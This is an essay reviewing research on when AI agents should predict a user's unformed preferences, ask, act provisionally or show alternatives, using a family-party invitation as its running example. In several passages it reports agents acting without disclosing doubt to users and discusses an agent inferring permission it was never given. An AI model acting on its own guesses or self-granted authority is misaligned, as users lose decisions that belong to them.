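Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to something one option offers. Someone choosing between law and philosophy might commit to intellectual excitement and so come to have most reason to be a philosopher. Someone else with the same options might commit to financial security and so come to have most reason to be a lawyer, without either person having misjudged anything.

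On this view, even a perfect prediction does not supply the commitment a user would make by deciding. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the user, if asked, would commit to mending the family quarrel and invite the uncle. That commitment would give the user the extra reason to invite him. If the agent sends the card without asking, nobody has committed to anything. The uncle comes to the party in both cases, but only a user who had decided to mend the quarrel would also have that reason to call him at Christmas.

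Chang draws a similar conclusion about AI. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she said that machines could predict how people would commit, but that their values and ours would become misaligned if people didn't actually commit. An agent apparently can't make the commitment for the user either. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots lack the power to commit, and Chang told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that machines can't exercise it for us.

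Chang acknowledges that creating reasons by committing may seem strange. Philosophers who reject the idea could say it is indeterminate what the user should do about the uncle. She replies that it would then always be rational to settle a hard choice arbitrarily, which fails to explain why the choice is hard. Her reply seems right about the uncle, since few people would be happy to flip a coin over him, but it is less persuasive about the sorbet.

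Her view also doesn't require people to commit in every hard choice. She says that even choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven can be a hard choice, and that people can rationally "drift" into one option, perhaps because it is easiest, without putting themselves behind it. But drifters still choose what they do, so a user who never learned that there was a question about the uncle has neither committed nor drifted.

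An agent may also struggle to recognize these choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimize several objectives can't identify incommensurable options, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, which can write that a choice is hard but may not do so at the right times.

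### When the agent can ask

The hospital debate is about patients who can't decide for themselves. In Funer and Hempeler's order of priority, relatives turn to substituted judgment only after better options have failed. An agent that predicts a user's answer when it could easily reach them skips the best option, asking the user, to save time.

The reasons for letting people decide also apply more fully to a user than to an unconscious patient. The user can resent the agent's decision, or learn something about themselves by making it. They can make demands the agent ought to respect. They may also have to answer for the result. If the mother asks why her brother isn't there, a user who chose to leave him out can explain and defend the choice. If the agent made the choice, the user can only say that the software predicted they would want it, even if the prediction was right. An agent deciding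 whether to ask would have to count this loss separately from the harm of a wrong guess.

However, the stakes are usually much lower than in a hospital. Nobody needs to take responsibility for the colour of an envelope, and a user who had to approve every detail would have less time for decisions they cared about. For small choices, the agent may not even need to predict the user's exact answer. Broström and Johansson suggest that relatives' main duty might be to avoid a decision the patient would never have made, and an agent choosing envelopes can sensibly follow the same standard.

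They also suggest that trying to decide as the patient would have may be useful because it stops relatives from imposing their own tastes. Predicting the user's answer could likewise keep an agent from imposing its own preferences, even when the prediction isn't a substitute for the user's decision.

### "You decide"

A user can also delegate a choice deliberately. If the agent asks about the uncle and the user replies "you decide", the user has decided who will choose. The reply is performative in Buchanan and Brock's sense because it gives the agent an authority it didn't have before. If the agent then leaves the uncle out, it hasn't taken the choice away from the user, even if the user would have invited him. The user is also partly responsible for the result, because they delegated the choice.

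The agent still has to work out what "you decide" means. The user may want it to choose what they would have chosen, in which case an accurate prediction is what they asked for. They may want it to do what seems best for the mother, or they may not care. They may also be avoiding a painful subject, but an adult is allowed to let someone else make a decision they don't want to face.

People can give permission in advance for a prediction to be used. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want a predictor to help with their treatment if an accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2% were against it. If someone has put this wish in writing, using the predictor carries out their own decision, but doctors can't treat the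 survey as permission to use one on anybody else.

Silence is different, because people can't knowingly hand over a choice they haven't noticed. The user who typed "send the invitations to the family" wasn't thinking about the uncle, and so didn't leave the decision about him to the agent. They probably weren't thinking about envelopes either, but anyone who delegates invitations can expect the agent to pick some. The instruction therefore gives the agent authority over the ordinary details of the job, but it is much harder to read it as permission to settle a family quarrel.

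An agent might try to get around this by predicting the permission too, reasoning that the user, if asked about the uncle, would probably say "you decide". Earp and colleagues want their predictor to estimate how patients would like others to make decisions for them, as well as which treatments they would want. That makes sense for patients who can no longer say what they want. But if a predicted "you decide" counted as real permission, an agent could give itself authority over anything it expected the user to delegate, without the user having delegated any of it.

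Real permission also has limits. A user who says "you decide" about inviting the uncle in June has delegated only that decision, and the agent shouldn't treat the reply as permission to decide whether to invite him at Christmas.

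## Asking a user who does not yet know

If the agent asks about the uncle, the user may reply "I don't know" or type "leave him out" only because the message seemed to need an answer. Asking stops the agent from deciding without telling the user, but it doesn't give the user a preference to report.

Kim and colleagues instructed two small models to help simulated users work out what they wanted from a piece of writing or a drawing. Llama 3.1 mainly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and its average score for uncovering what they wanted fell from 44.3 to 40.4. Qwen3 offered concrete options instead, and its score rose slightly, from 41.0 to 42.4.

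### Questions, examples and explanations

The model that Saracay and colleagues built for novice shoppers, called CoPref, also describes how an agent can add to the set of features a shopper has preferences about. The set at turn t of a conversation, S_t, can only grow:

S_1 ⊆ S_2 ⊆ S_3 ⊆ …

The model sorts features into three kinds, with names borrowed from economics. A shopper can state a preference about a search feature, such as size, as soon as the agent asks. They need to see examples before they can state one about an experience feature, such as the shape of a collar, and they need an explanation for a credence feature, such as whether a fabric should be viscose or lyocell. A feature joins the shopper's set when the agent brings it up in the right way. Asking about an experience feature does not add it to the set, but an example or an explanation also adds a search feature.

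One simulated shopper is looking for a black cotton dress with a frilled collar, puff sleeves and a gathered waist, for up to $40. The model gives this shopper preferences about 31 features, but at the start they know only four of them. They want a dress, in an A-line shape (narrow at the top and wider at the hem), with no hood and no pockets. GPT-5.2 opened with eight questions, including these:

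| GPT-5.2 asks about | Kind of feature for this shopper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion, colour and pattern | Search | The shopper wants something casual, black and plain |
| Budget | Experience | No preference until the agent shows some dresses |
| Fabric | Credence | The shopper asks for an explanation |

GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions, some of them repeats, before it looked at what the shop sold. It then showed the shopper two rounds of dresses and described them in detail. The shopper formed many of the missing preferences, and the agent found the right dress on the last of ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the same shopper eight questions and stopped after four turns without finding the dress.

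The budget row is odd, because most people have some idea of what they would spend on a dress before they see one. Saracay and colleagues sorted the features using people's past purchases, without asking anyone which questions they could answer. If black clothes made up a much larger share of a person's purchases than of the catalogue, colour became a search feature for that person. Features they chose at about the catalogue's rate became experience features, and those they rarely chose became credence features. Under this method, all 100 clothes shoppers needed an example before they could say whether they wanted something waterproof, and all 100 readers needed an explanation before they could name an author. Simple questions would probably work better with real people than they do in the model.

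### Twenty-five people and a sweater

In the sweater study, 25 participants considered ten features, such as neckline or material. For each one, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, 11 of them for both kinds and 14 for only one.

This is decent evidence that ordinary shoppers can't answer everything an agent might ask. It also supports the claim that the kind a feature falls into depends on the person, since gender was the only feature that every participant found equally easy. Examples led to a stated preference more often than explanations did (85% against 75%), but participants chose which help they got, so this doesn't show that examples work better. Nobody who said they were unsure had to answer without help, and some of them might have given the same answer if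 the form had required one.

### What the shopping agents got wrong

For CoShop, a benchmark based on the model, Saracay and colleagues created 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. An agent talked to each shopper for up to five turns, searched the catalogue and recommended five items. The shopper then picked one, using only the preferences formed by that point. The pair succeeded if that was the target item. None of the five language models tested, all since superseded, scored above 56% in any catalogue. GPT-5.2 scored 56% on clothes but only 6% on books.

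The researchers also ran the agents in two easier conditions. The table gives averages across the three catalogues for the two larger commercial models.

| Model | Agent knows every preference from the start | Shopper can answer any question | Shopper has to form some preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 51.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 57.0% | 27.7% |

GPT-5.2 illustrates the difficulty of an unformed preference better than Claude does. It lost about 6 points when it had to ask shoppers who could answer anything, and another 29 when some of the answers didn't exist yet. Claude fell further, from 94.3% to 27.6%, but almost two-thirds of that fall happened when it only had to ask the right questions of shoppers who could answer anything.

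Saracay and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Some agents' reports left out or misdescribed features, so the shopper couldn't recognize the right item among the five. For most models, though, the bigger problem was that the conversation had developed too few of the shopper's preferences. On average, no model brought out more than 54% of them in any catalogue. Shoppers given complete descriptions and all their preferences chose better from the five items than the agents did.

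The agents didn't use their turns well. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, but a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. In one conversation about a T-shirt, it asked eight such questions in a row, checking whether the shopper was "still set on" crew neck, short sleeves and so on. No model volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. When another shopper said they weren't sure yet about sleeves and were open to any length, GPT-5.2 noted that sleeves were flexible and moved on to its search. It treated "I'm not sure" as "I don't mind", and an agent could make the same mistake with the uncle.

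Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones raised its average accuracy from 36% to 46%. Giving it the shopper's purchase history instead lowered its accuracy in all three catalogues, most of all on films, where it fell from 46% to 24%. The history didn't make up for questions the agent didn't ask, contrary to what defenders of prediction expect, though GPT-4.1 mini is an old and fairly weak model.

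The benchmark is also strict, since only the exact target counts as a success. Many of the shoppers who failed still got something close to what they were supposed to want. On a score that gives credit for partly matching items, GPT-5.2's clothes shoppers averaged 92 out of 100, compared with 68 for a random item.

### Whether the preference was found or made

Each shopper's target is something a real person bought or rated highly. The dress was not made of sustainable materials, so the shopper in the model prefers a dress that isn't. The person who bought it more likely never thought about sustainability, or accepted the material because they liked the collar. In the model, however, an agent that explains sustainable fabrics will always find that the shopper wants a dress without them.

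Saracay and colleagues argue that agents should help people construct preferences, but their simulated shoppers can only discover preferences the researchers gave them. Kim and colleagues, whose simulated users also have hidden wishes, acknowledge that an assistant in such a model can't steer people towards anything they weren't already disposed to want. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulates people whose wishes change during a conversation, but it too starts from a problem with a known answer and works backwards from it to write the earlier messages. Researchers fix the preferences or answers in advance so that they have something to score, as with the stored answers in other tests of asking.

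The T-shirt conversation shows what this leaves out. The shopper first asked for a simple black T-shirt, and by the third round the agent was asking whether the floral print should be subtle or bold. The simulated shopper can only state preferences that match its target, so the target included a floral print from the start. A real person who went from a plain T-shirt to a floral one might have discovered that they liked floral prints, or the agent might have talked them into it.

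There is some evidence that people mostly refine a leaning they already have. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with an AI assistant, and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of the conversations. Some participants said that the model trained to help them explore had anticipated what they were thinking. But if an assistant had led someone step by step towards a particular tone, that person wouldn't show a reversal either, and might well feel that the assistant had anticipated their thinking.

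Researchers could better separate the two explanations by randomizing the examples. Suppose 200 shoppers can't say which neckline they want. An agent shows half of them examples that make V-necks look good, and the other half examples that favour round necks. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second choose a V-neck, then at least about 25% of shoppers would have answered differently after seeing the other examples, so the agent at least partly shaped their answers.

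Equal percentages wouldn't prove that everyone had found an existing preference, because the examples could have swayed some people one way and some the other. The researchers could also predict each person's choice from their history before showing them any examples. If those predictions were more accurate than guesses based on general popularity, whichever examples the person saw, something about the person was already shaping the answer. The researchers could then ask again a few weeks later, using the other set of examples. A preference that survived would be useful to an agent, but the first set could still have created it, since some constructed preferences last.

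### How asking steers

One objection to asking is that the agent chooses the question's wording and often a list of options. *Self-reports*, a review of survey research, concludes that wording, format and context strongly influence what people report. In one experiment, Schuman and Presser (1981) asked people what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When a list of answers included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave an answer in that category when there was no list.

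The list may have reminded people of something they already believed, so the gap doesn't mean most of them made up a preference on the spot. But it does mean that a list can largely determine what people consider when they answer. If the agent offers "invite him to dinner" and "leave him out", the user may not think of inviting him only for drinks.

The order of the list matters too. According to *Measurement*, people reading a list tend to consider the options in order, and may settle on one as soon as they think of a good reason for it. An option that readily brings such reasons to mind is therefore more likely to be chosen when it is near the top. This can decide a close choice, as can the order in which a user recalls memories of the uncle.

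These effects are another way the model's own tendencies can influence the outcome. The model writes the options, and some of Kim and colleagues' participants found theirs "a bit standardised". If thousands of users with estranged relatives all choose from the same three suggestions, the model has narrowed their choices in the same way, even though each user made the final choice.

Asking can also make people less careful about what follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before recommending an option. Two in three recommendations broke a requirement still visible on the screen. For example, if someone said they would install the lock themselves, the assistant might respect that but recommend an installation that took two weeks when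 the deadline was one week.

| | Assistant asked first | Assistant didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

It was reasonable for people to accept more of the correct recommendations, which fitted what they had just said they wanted, but not to accept more of the faulty ones. People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a recommendation when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel something is settled once the assistant has asked about it and used the answer. Their participants didn't have to live with the lock, and might have checked more carefully if they had. But a user who tells the agent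 to invite the uncle only for drinks may still not notice that his card says dinner at seven.

### What asking still adds

Steering makes asking more like silent prediction, but important differences remain. A user who is asked learns that there is a choice and can reject the agent's framing, by writing "ask Mum first" or "could he just come for the cake?". The answer is also the user's decision, even if the wording influenced it, whereas a prediction is not. Asking leaves a record too, so anyone who later suspects that the wording was loaded can read the message, while a silent prediction may never have involved any particular wording.

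In the earlier example, users would exclude their uncle 90% of the time if the agent wrote "Shall I leave your uncle out?" and 60% of the time if it wrote "Shall I invite your uncle?". The wording has a lot of influence, since it changes the result for about 30 users in 100. But even after the more slanted question, 10 users in 100 would invite him, while agents that acted on the likelier answer without asking would leave out every uncle.

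Rejecting a question takes effort, so a busy user may pick the nearest option instead. An agent can make rejecting it easier by including "I haven't decided yet" among the replies and saying when it needs an answer. The sweater shoppers had a similar option, and all of them used it at least once. An agent that offers only "yes" and "no" will get more answers, but it won't be able to tell which ones the user made up to dismiss the message.

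### Bringing out what the user has not considered

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026), by Thariq Shihipar of its technical staff, collects methods for finding out what one wants from a programming project. He uses different methods for things he knows he hasn't decided, things he would recognize if he saw them, and things he hasn't considered at all.

To find what he hasn't considered, he asks Claude for a "blind spot pass", in which he says how much he knows about a subject and Claude explains what he ought to be asking. When he would recognize what he wants on sight, he asks for rough prototypes to react to before any real work begins, such as four very different designs for a page. Once he has explored the options, he has Claude interview him one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the program's structure. When he can't describe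 what he wants, he points to existing code that does something similar. He also has Claude write a plan that begins with the decisions he is most likely to change.

One of his examples shows why the choice of method matters. A video he was making looked dull, and he knew this had to do with colour grading, the adjustment of a film's colours. He first asked for several versions to choose from, but realized he didn't know what good colour grading looked like, so he asked Claude to teach him about it. In Saracay and colleagues' terms, he had treated a credence feature as an experience feature. This is one skilled user's account of what works for him, from the company that sells the model, and he didn't test it against other methods. But it agrees with the finding from shopping research that examples help only people who know enough to judge them.

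Shihipar starts most of these exercises himself. A user who hasn't noticed there is anything to decide about the uncle won't request a blind spot pass, so the agent has to start. It could bring up the uncle before the envelopes, since inviting him affects the headcount for the restaurant. It could draft two seating plans, one with him and one without, to help the user imagine the evening. It could also mention that the mother asked after him at Christmas.

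These methods can steer the user more strongly than a plain question. An agent that mentions Christmas but not the angry letter he sent in March has told the user only one side of the history. Showing several options helps less if they are all alike, which was a weakness of the models in Kim and colleagues' study. So the agent should offer distinct options, include facts on both sides, and let the user ask for more.

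The case of the uncle also doesn't fit any of the three kinds of feature very well. Examples and explanations supply information, but the user may already have all they need. The decision is still painful, and the most useful thing the agent can do may be to give the user until Thursday to think about it.

### How choosing makes preferences more stable

People's preferences can settle as they make more choices. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied this with unpleasant noises, because hardly anyone has a settled preference among them. They paid 84 students to listen to noises that differed in loudness, length and pay. Some students began with 20 hard choices, such as between a long, quiet noise and a short, loud one that paid more. Others began with 20 easy choices between two noises that differed only in pay. Two more groups only read about the noises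 or listened to them. Everyone then made 45 hard choices and rated the noises at the end.

The students who began with easy choices were more confident later than those who began with hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that these students gained confidence without learning much about what they wanted, and that hard choices did more to stabilize preferences. The claim about hard choices has weaker support, because the groups didn't differ significantly in how often their choices contradicted their final ratings. But the other three groups became more consistent during the 45 choices, while the hard-choice group showed no clear trend, as one would expect if its members had already worked out their preferences.

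An agent could produce the same false confidence by asking "Shall I leave your uncle out with a kind note, or without one?" The user would answer at once and feel sure, without facing the difficult part of the decision. A question about the trade-off, such as whether the mother's pleasure is worth the risk of a row, is less comfortable, but the user is more likely to stick with the answer.

In another of their studies, 39 students chose 12 times from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all six ovens in the study. Their choices went against their final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Someone choosing at random would do so about 67% of the time, so the students started only slightly better than chance and were still quite inconsistent at the end. The later choices were closer in time to the ratings, which could explain some of the improvement.

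Choosing between options may make people surer of their preferences than reading about the options does. In a study of 182 students, those who chose between two products were somewhat more certain of how much each feature mattered than those who only read about them, though the difference was borderline. If this is right, an agent that always predicts may keep a user's preferences from forming, while one that asks a few times about a recurring choice, such as where to book dinner, may later be able to predict the answer reliably.

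People don't always keep preferring what they liked at first. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish preferences that become more precise with experience from acquired tastes, which change direction. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. An agent that learned from the first few orders and then stopped asking would keep choosing the light beer, and the user might never find out that they could like anything else.

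## Choosing between predicting, asking and acting provisionally

When the user already has an answer, an agent should ask for it if the expected loss to the user from a guess, (1 − p)L, is greater than the burden of the question, c. This rule is incomplete when the user hasn't made up their mind, because the user may lose something by not making the decision themselves, even if the agent guesses it correctly, and a question may not get an answer.

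Let A be what the user loses by not making the decision, and r the chance that a question gets a usable answer. The agent should then ask when

r[(1 − p)L + A] > c.

This version is only an illustration. It doesn't come from the literature, and the numbers in the example below are invented.

### The uncle's invitation in numbers

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the user would leave the uncle out (p = 0.7). If that guess is wrong, the user can fix it with a two-minute phone call (L = 2). A short question takes the user one minute to read and answer (c = 1). Guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than the one minute the question takes, so under the standard rule the agent leaves the uncle out without asking.

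But the user will have to explain the guest list to their mother. Suppose they would spend four minutes to avoid having this decision made for them (A = 4). The total at stake is now 4.6 minutes.

If the agent sends only "Shall I invite your uncle?", it might take one minute of the user's time and get a usable answer 40% of the time. The user then gains 0.4 × 4.6 − 1 = 0.84 minutes compared with a guess. A longer message could suggest inviting him only for drinks and give reasons for and against. If that takes two minutes but gets a usable answer 80% of the time, the gain is 0.8 × 4.6 − 2 = 1.68 minutes.

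The table shows how the gain from asking depends on A.

| A (minutes) | Gain from the short question | Gain from the longer message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | −1.52 |
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.72 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 2.44 | 4.88 |

Below 1.9 minutes the agent should guess, and above it the agent should send the longer message. (Both break even at the same point because the longer message doubles both the cost and the chance of an answer.)

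The accuracy of the prediction matters much less here. When A is 4, the longer message gains 2 minutes if the agent's guess is no better than a coin toss and 1.2 minutes if the guess is certain to be right. When A is 0, neither question is worth sending, even if the guess is no better than a coin toss.

Better predictions wouldn't reveal A either. An agent might be 70% sure about the uncle and 70% sure that the user would pick cream envelopes. It could check a thousand such predictions against users' replies to learn how often it was right, but each reply records only what the user chose, not how much they would have minded the agent choosing for them.

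*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) studies assistants that offer help unasked. It shows that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs something is not generally the best rule for deciding when to step in, because the value of stepping in can vary while that probability stays the same.

A is also hard to measure directly. Few people have considered how many minutes they would give up to make a decision themselves, so they would probably construct an answer on the spot. The agent can still roughly estimate A from who will be held responsible for the result and whether it affects someone close to the user.

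There is slightly more evidence about r. In Saracay and colleagues' study, roughly four in five of the sweater shoppers' requests for help led to a stated preference, so 0.8 is plausible for a sweater, though r may be lower for a family quarrel. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, includes "triggered preferences" that form only after the agent brings up relevant information. A direct question can't elicit them before then, so r is zero.

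The formula simplifies what happens after the agent asks. It assigns no value to a reply of "I don't know", although the user has at least learned that there is a decision to make. It assigns full value to "leave him out", even if the user typed it only to clear a notification. A reply of "you decide" should also count as usable.

### Signs that the user has not decided

An agent can't use the revised rule well unless it suspects that a preference is unformed. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* gives a model instructions for sorting the gaps in a task. A missing order number is "epistemic", meaning that someone has the fact and the agent needs to get it. A choice between two colours or two delivery speeds is "aleatoric", a term usually applied to chance, because the user still has to choose. These instructions would correctly classify the uncle's invitation as aleatoric. But they would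 also classify delivery speed that way for a user who has picked the cheapest delivery every time for ten years, so the agent needs other signs that a preference is unformed.

One sign is a conflict between things the user values, such as the mother's happiness and a peaceful evening. The most direct evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 people analysed in the larger study went against their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs, and 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion.

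Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when the decision was harder. The amount of information doesn't explain the difference, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in as many ways as those in the contested pairs. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

This makes a conflict of values a fairly good sign that a user is undecided, but some people have already settled such conflicts. On the contested pairs, some participants chose the same patient every time, while others divided their choices almost evenly. An agent also shouldn't conclude that a user is undecided because people in general disagree. Participants split 53 to 47 on one pair, yet on average they gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

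The agent can also look for similar past choices that conflict. If the user invited a difficult cousin to one party but not the next, the user may have no settled view about inviting her, or the cousin may have fallen out with everyone between the parties. Conflicting choices are more reliable evidence of an unsettled preference when the situations were nearly identical, which is rare in family life.

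A short record without conflicts is weak evidence that a preference is stable. Someone who goes against their usual answer 14% of the time will give the same answer twice in a row with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 76%, so an agent with only two past choices to compare would usually fail to notice the instability. With ten choices, it would still miss the instability about 22% of the time.

An agent can look for another sign that a preference is not yet formed, without contacting the user, by predicting the reply to several wordings of the question. If it predicts a 90% chance that the user will leave the uncle out under one wording and 60% under another, the user's answer may depend on the wording too. But the difference may come from the model, since language models are also sensitive to wording. The agent could check by rewording a question that the user has certainly settled, such as the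 one about the sister's meal. If that prediction also changes, the test gives little evidence about whether the user has settled the question of the uncle. A prediction that stays the same across wordings is also weak evidence, since a model can be consistently wrong.

Unfamiliarity is a good sign that the user lacks information. But all the sweater shoppers asked for some help, including the 28% who said they knew sweaters very well. An agent that relied on unfamiliarity would also miss the case of the uncle, whom the user has known all their life. And it would wrongly flag new questions whose answers are obvious to this user, such as whether to accept the restaurant's offer of free desserts in return for photographs of their mother.

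Researchers don't seem to have tested whether an agent can use these signs to identify undecided users. Even fairly good signs would produce many false alarms, because most open choices in a task are minor. Suppose a task has 100 open choices, and the user is undecided about 5 that matter to them. If a sign flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest, it flags 4 choices worth asking about and 19 that aren't. So an agent that sees a sign should consider what the user would lose by not deciding, rather than ask automatically.

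Tests of agents on phones have found a similar trade-off. In *iPrefBench* (2026), telling agents to look for ambiguities before starting made them ask more of the necessary questions, but also more unnecessary ones. Giving them more of the user's history made them ask fewer questions, and fewer of those were unnecessary. This helps when the history contains the answer, but a long history might also make an agent confident about a choice the user has never made.

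### Working while the question waits

While it waits for the user's answer, an agent can still design the card, collect the addresses and find out whether the restaurant has room for one more. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) offers a test for which steps are safe to take without an answer. If the same apartment is best whichever of two priorities the user puts first, the agent doesn't need to ask which comes first. Similarly, if the restaurant's only private room seats forty, the agent can book it without knowing whether the uncle is coming.

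*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search for missing information, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It shows mathematically that having such work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, rather than saving the question for the end.

In one of their examples, a search has a 50% chance of finding the information, and the person is available half the time. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers 50% of the time. If it has one unit of other work left, it should ask at once, because it can work while waiting for a reply, whereas searching would delay the work. The person then answers 75% of the time.

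The model assumes that the person knows the answer and gives it correctly. If they don't know yet, asking early has the further advantage of giving them time to think. However, the agent in the model can withdraw its question if a search succeeds, whereas no search could find a decision about the uncle that the user hasn't made, and finding another angry email would only change the agent's guess.

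Gulati and colleagues' timing results also support asking early, at least on short tasks with online tools, where learning the goal late helped little. So it is usually better to ask and hold back the work that depends on the answer.

Acting provisionally fails when the agent misjudges which work depends on the user's answer. If the user is still deciding whether to invite a thirty-first guest, a finished seating plan for thirty makes that guest seem like a nuisance and biases the decision. Acting provisionally also fails when the user hasn't replied by the deadline. If the cards have to go out on Friday, the agent must then guess or miss the post.

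A user with several agents running may also get several questions at once. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each task on its own cannot always identify the best question to answer first, because that depends on which others are waiting. The downside of asking about the uncle therefore depends partly on what the user's other agents are doing.

### Acting now and reporting it

Sometimes the agent can pick an option the user can reverse and tell them about it. Anthropic's Shihipar uses this method for programming, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic developer shares prompting tips for Fable 5*. When Claude Code meets an unexpected case, he wants it to take the conservative option, record the departure from the plan in a notes file, and keep working. This suits code because a programmer can read the notes later and restore the earlier version.

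*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes acting provisionally in a general standard for when an agent may act. Every assumption behind the action has to meet one of three conditions: the agent has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled it, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone.

Agents have often acted without telling the user about their doubt. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents requests such as cancelling a reservation under a name, where the search results showed one matching record but gave the total as two. The agents had a tool for undoing the action. Those that had held back when the action was irreversible acted more often when it could be undone. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The experiment didn't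 include the newest models, which had never acted when the same kind of search came with an irreversible action.

A report works like a quick question that few people answer. If the user spends 15 seconds on it (c = 0.25) and takes up the decision 20% of the time, the gain in the uncle's case is 0.2 × 4.6 − 0.25 = 0.67 minutes. This is a little less than the gain from the short question and much less than the gain from the longer message. It also depends on the user reading the report in time.

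If the agent tells the user about its choice only after the invitations have gone out, it is too late to keep both options open. The agent can send the uncle a card the following week, but he may already have heard about the party from a nephew and will know that he was an afterthought. Withdrawing an invitation would be worse. Neither option is clearly the cautious one, since leaving him out could prolong the quarrel and inviting him could restart it.

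Software can help an agent recognize actions that are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, and by default its program asks the user before any action in the three least reversible classes. Sending thirty invitations would presumably trigger a request for approval. But a user asked "Send these 30 invitations?" could approve without noticing that the uncle was missing, so the agent would also have to ask whether to invite him.

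### Showing more than one version

An agent can produce a second guest list or seating plan in seconds, so it could prepare both versions and let the user compare them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar idea with Agentic Path Maps, which show a user the route an agent took and others it could have taken.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from a negative effect to a positive one. Participants gave their own estimate, saw results they believed an AI had produced, and then gave a new estimate. They saw a single analysis with an extreme result for one question, and either three analyses or all nine for the other.

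The researchers measured reliance on the extreme result by how far people moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The table gives the standardized effects of seeing several analyses instead of one, with the researchers' labels for the size of each effect.

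| Measure | Effect of seeing several analyses | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.63 | Very large |
| Distance from the middle result | −0.38 | Large |
| Width of the range people thought plausible | +0.09 | Very small |
| Time spent looking | +0.96 | Very large |
| Mental effort from the difficulty of the task | +0.40 | Very large |
| Mental effort from the way it was presented | +0.31 | Large |
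| Productive effort, of the kind that helps learning | +0.17 | Small |

People who saw only one analysis relied on it too much and rarely thought of other analyses. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative. One participant said that with several analyses on screen they did more of the work themselves, instead of "relying on the AI that this is the only way to do it". About two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses.

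The benefit took people an average of 138 extra seconds and more mental effort. Nine analyses reduced reliance on the extremes somewhat more than three did (an effect of −0.20) but were also more demanding (+0.22). With so few people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of seeing several analyses, because people who saw only one always saw an extreme one, while people who saw several also saw the middle result. An agent that showed one typical result would mislead people less. The participants were also estimating a fact, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing several versions helps anyone form a preference. It does suggest that a user who gets one finished guest list is unlikely to think of a different one.

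Preparing versions becomes impractical when a task has many open choices. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible parties, so the agent has to select a few and may leave out the one the user would have liked best. Preparing two versions also postpones the decision only until the agent sends one of them.

### Asking once for many choices

A user could instead tell the agent once how to handle a class of choices. *PrefIx* (2026), which tests whether agents adapt to how people like to work with them, distinguishes between users who want the agent to act without confirming, confirm once for a group of related actions, or confirm every action. If one two-minute question settles how to handle twenty later choices, the user spends an average of six seconds on each.

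*Vision* (2026) suggests how an assistant that runs a home or office might choose between a general question and a specific one. If it has been relying on what most people want, it could ask "Do you usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches your desk?" If it knows the user's habit but not the situation, it could ask whether they are working at the screen right now.

For the birthday, the agent could ask a general question such as "If I'm not sure whether you'd want someone there, should I check with you?" Most people could answer that more easily than the question about the uncle, but they might answer with the wrong cases in mind. A user thinking of second cousins might reply "no, just use your judgment", and the agent would then apply that answer to a family quarrel the user hadn't thought of.

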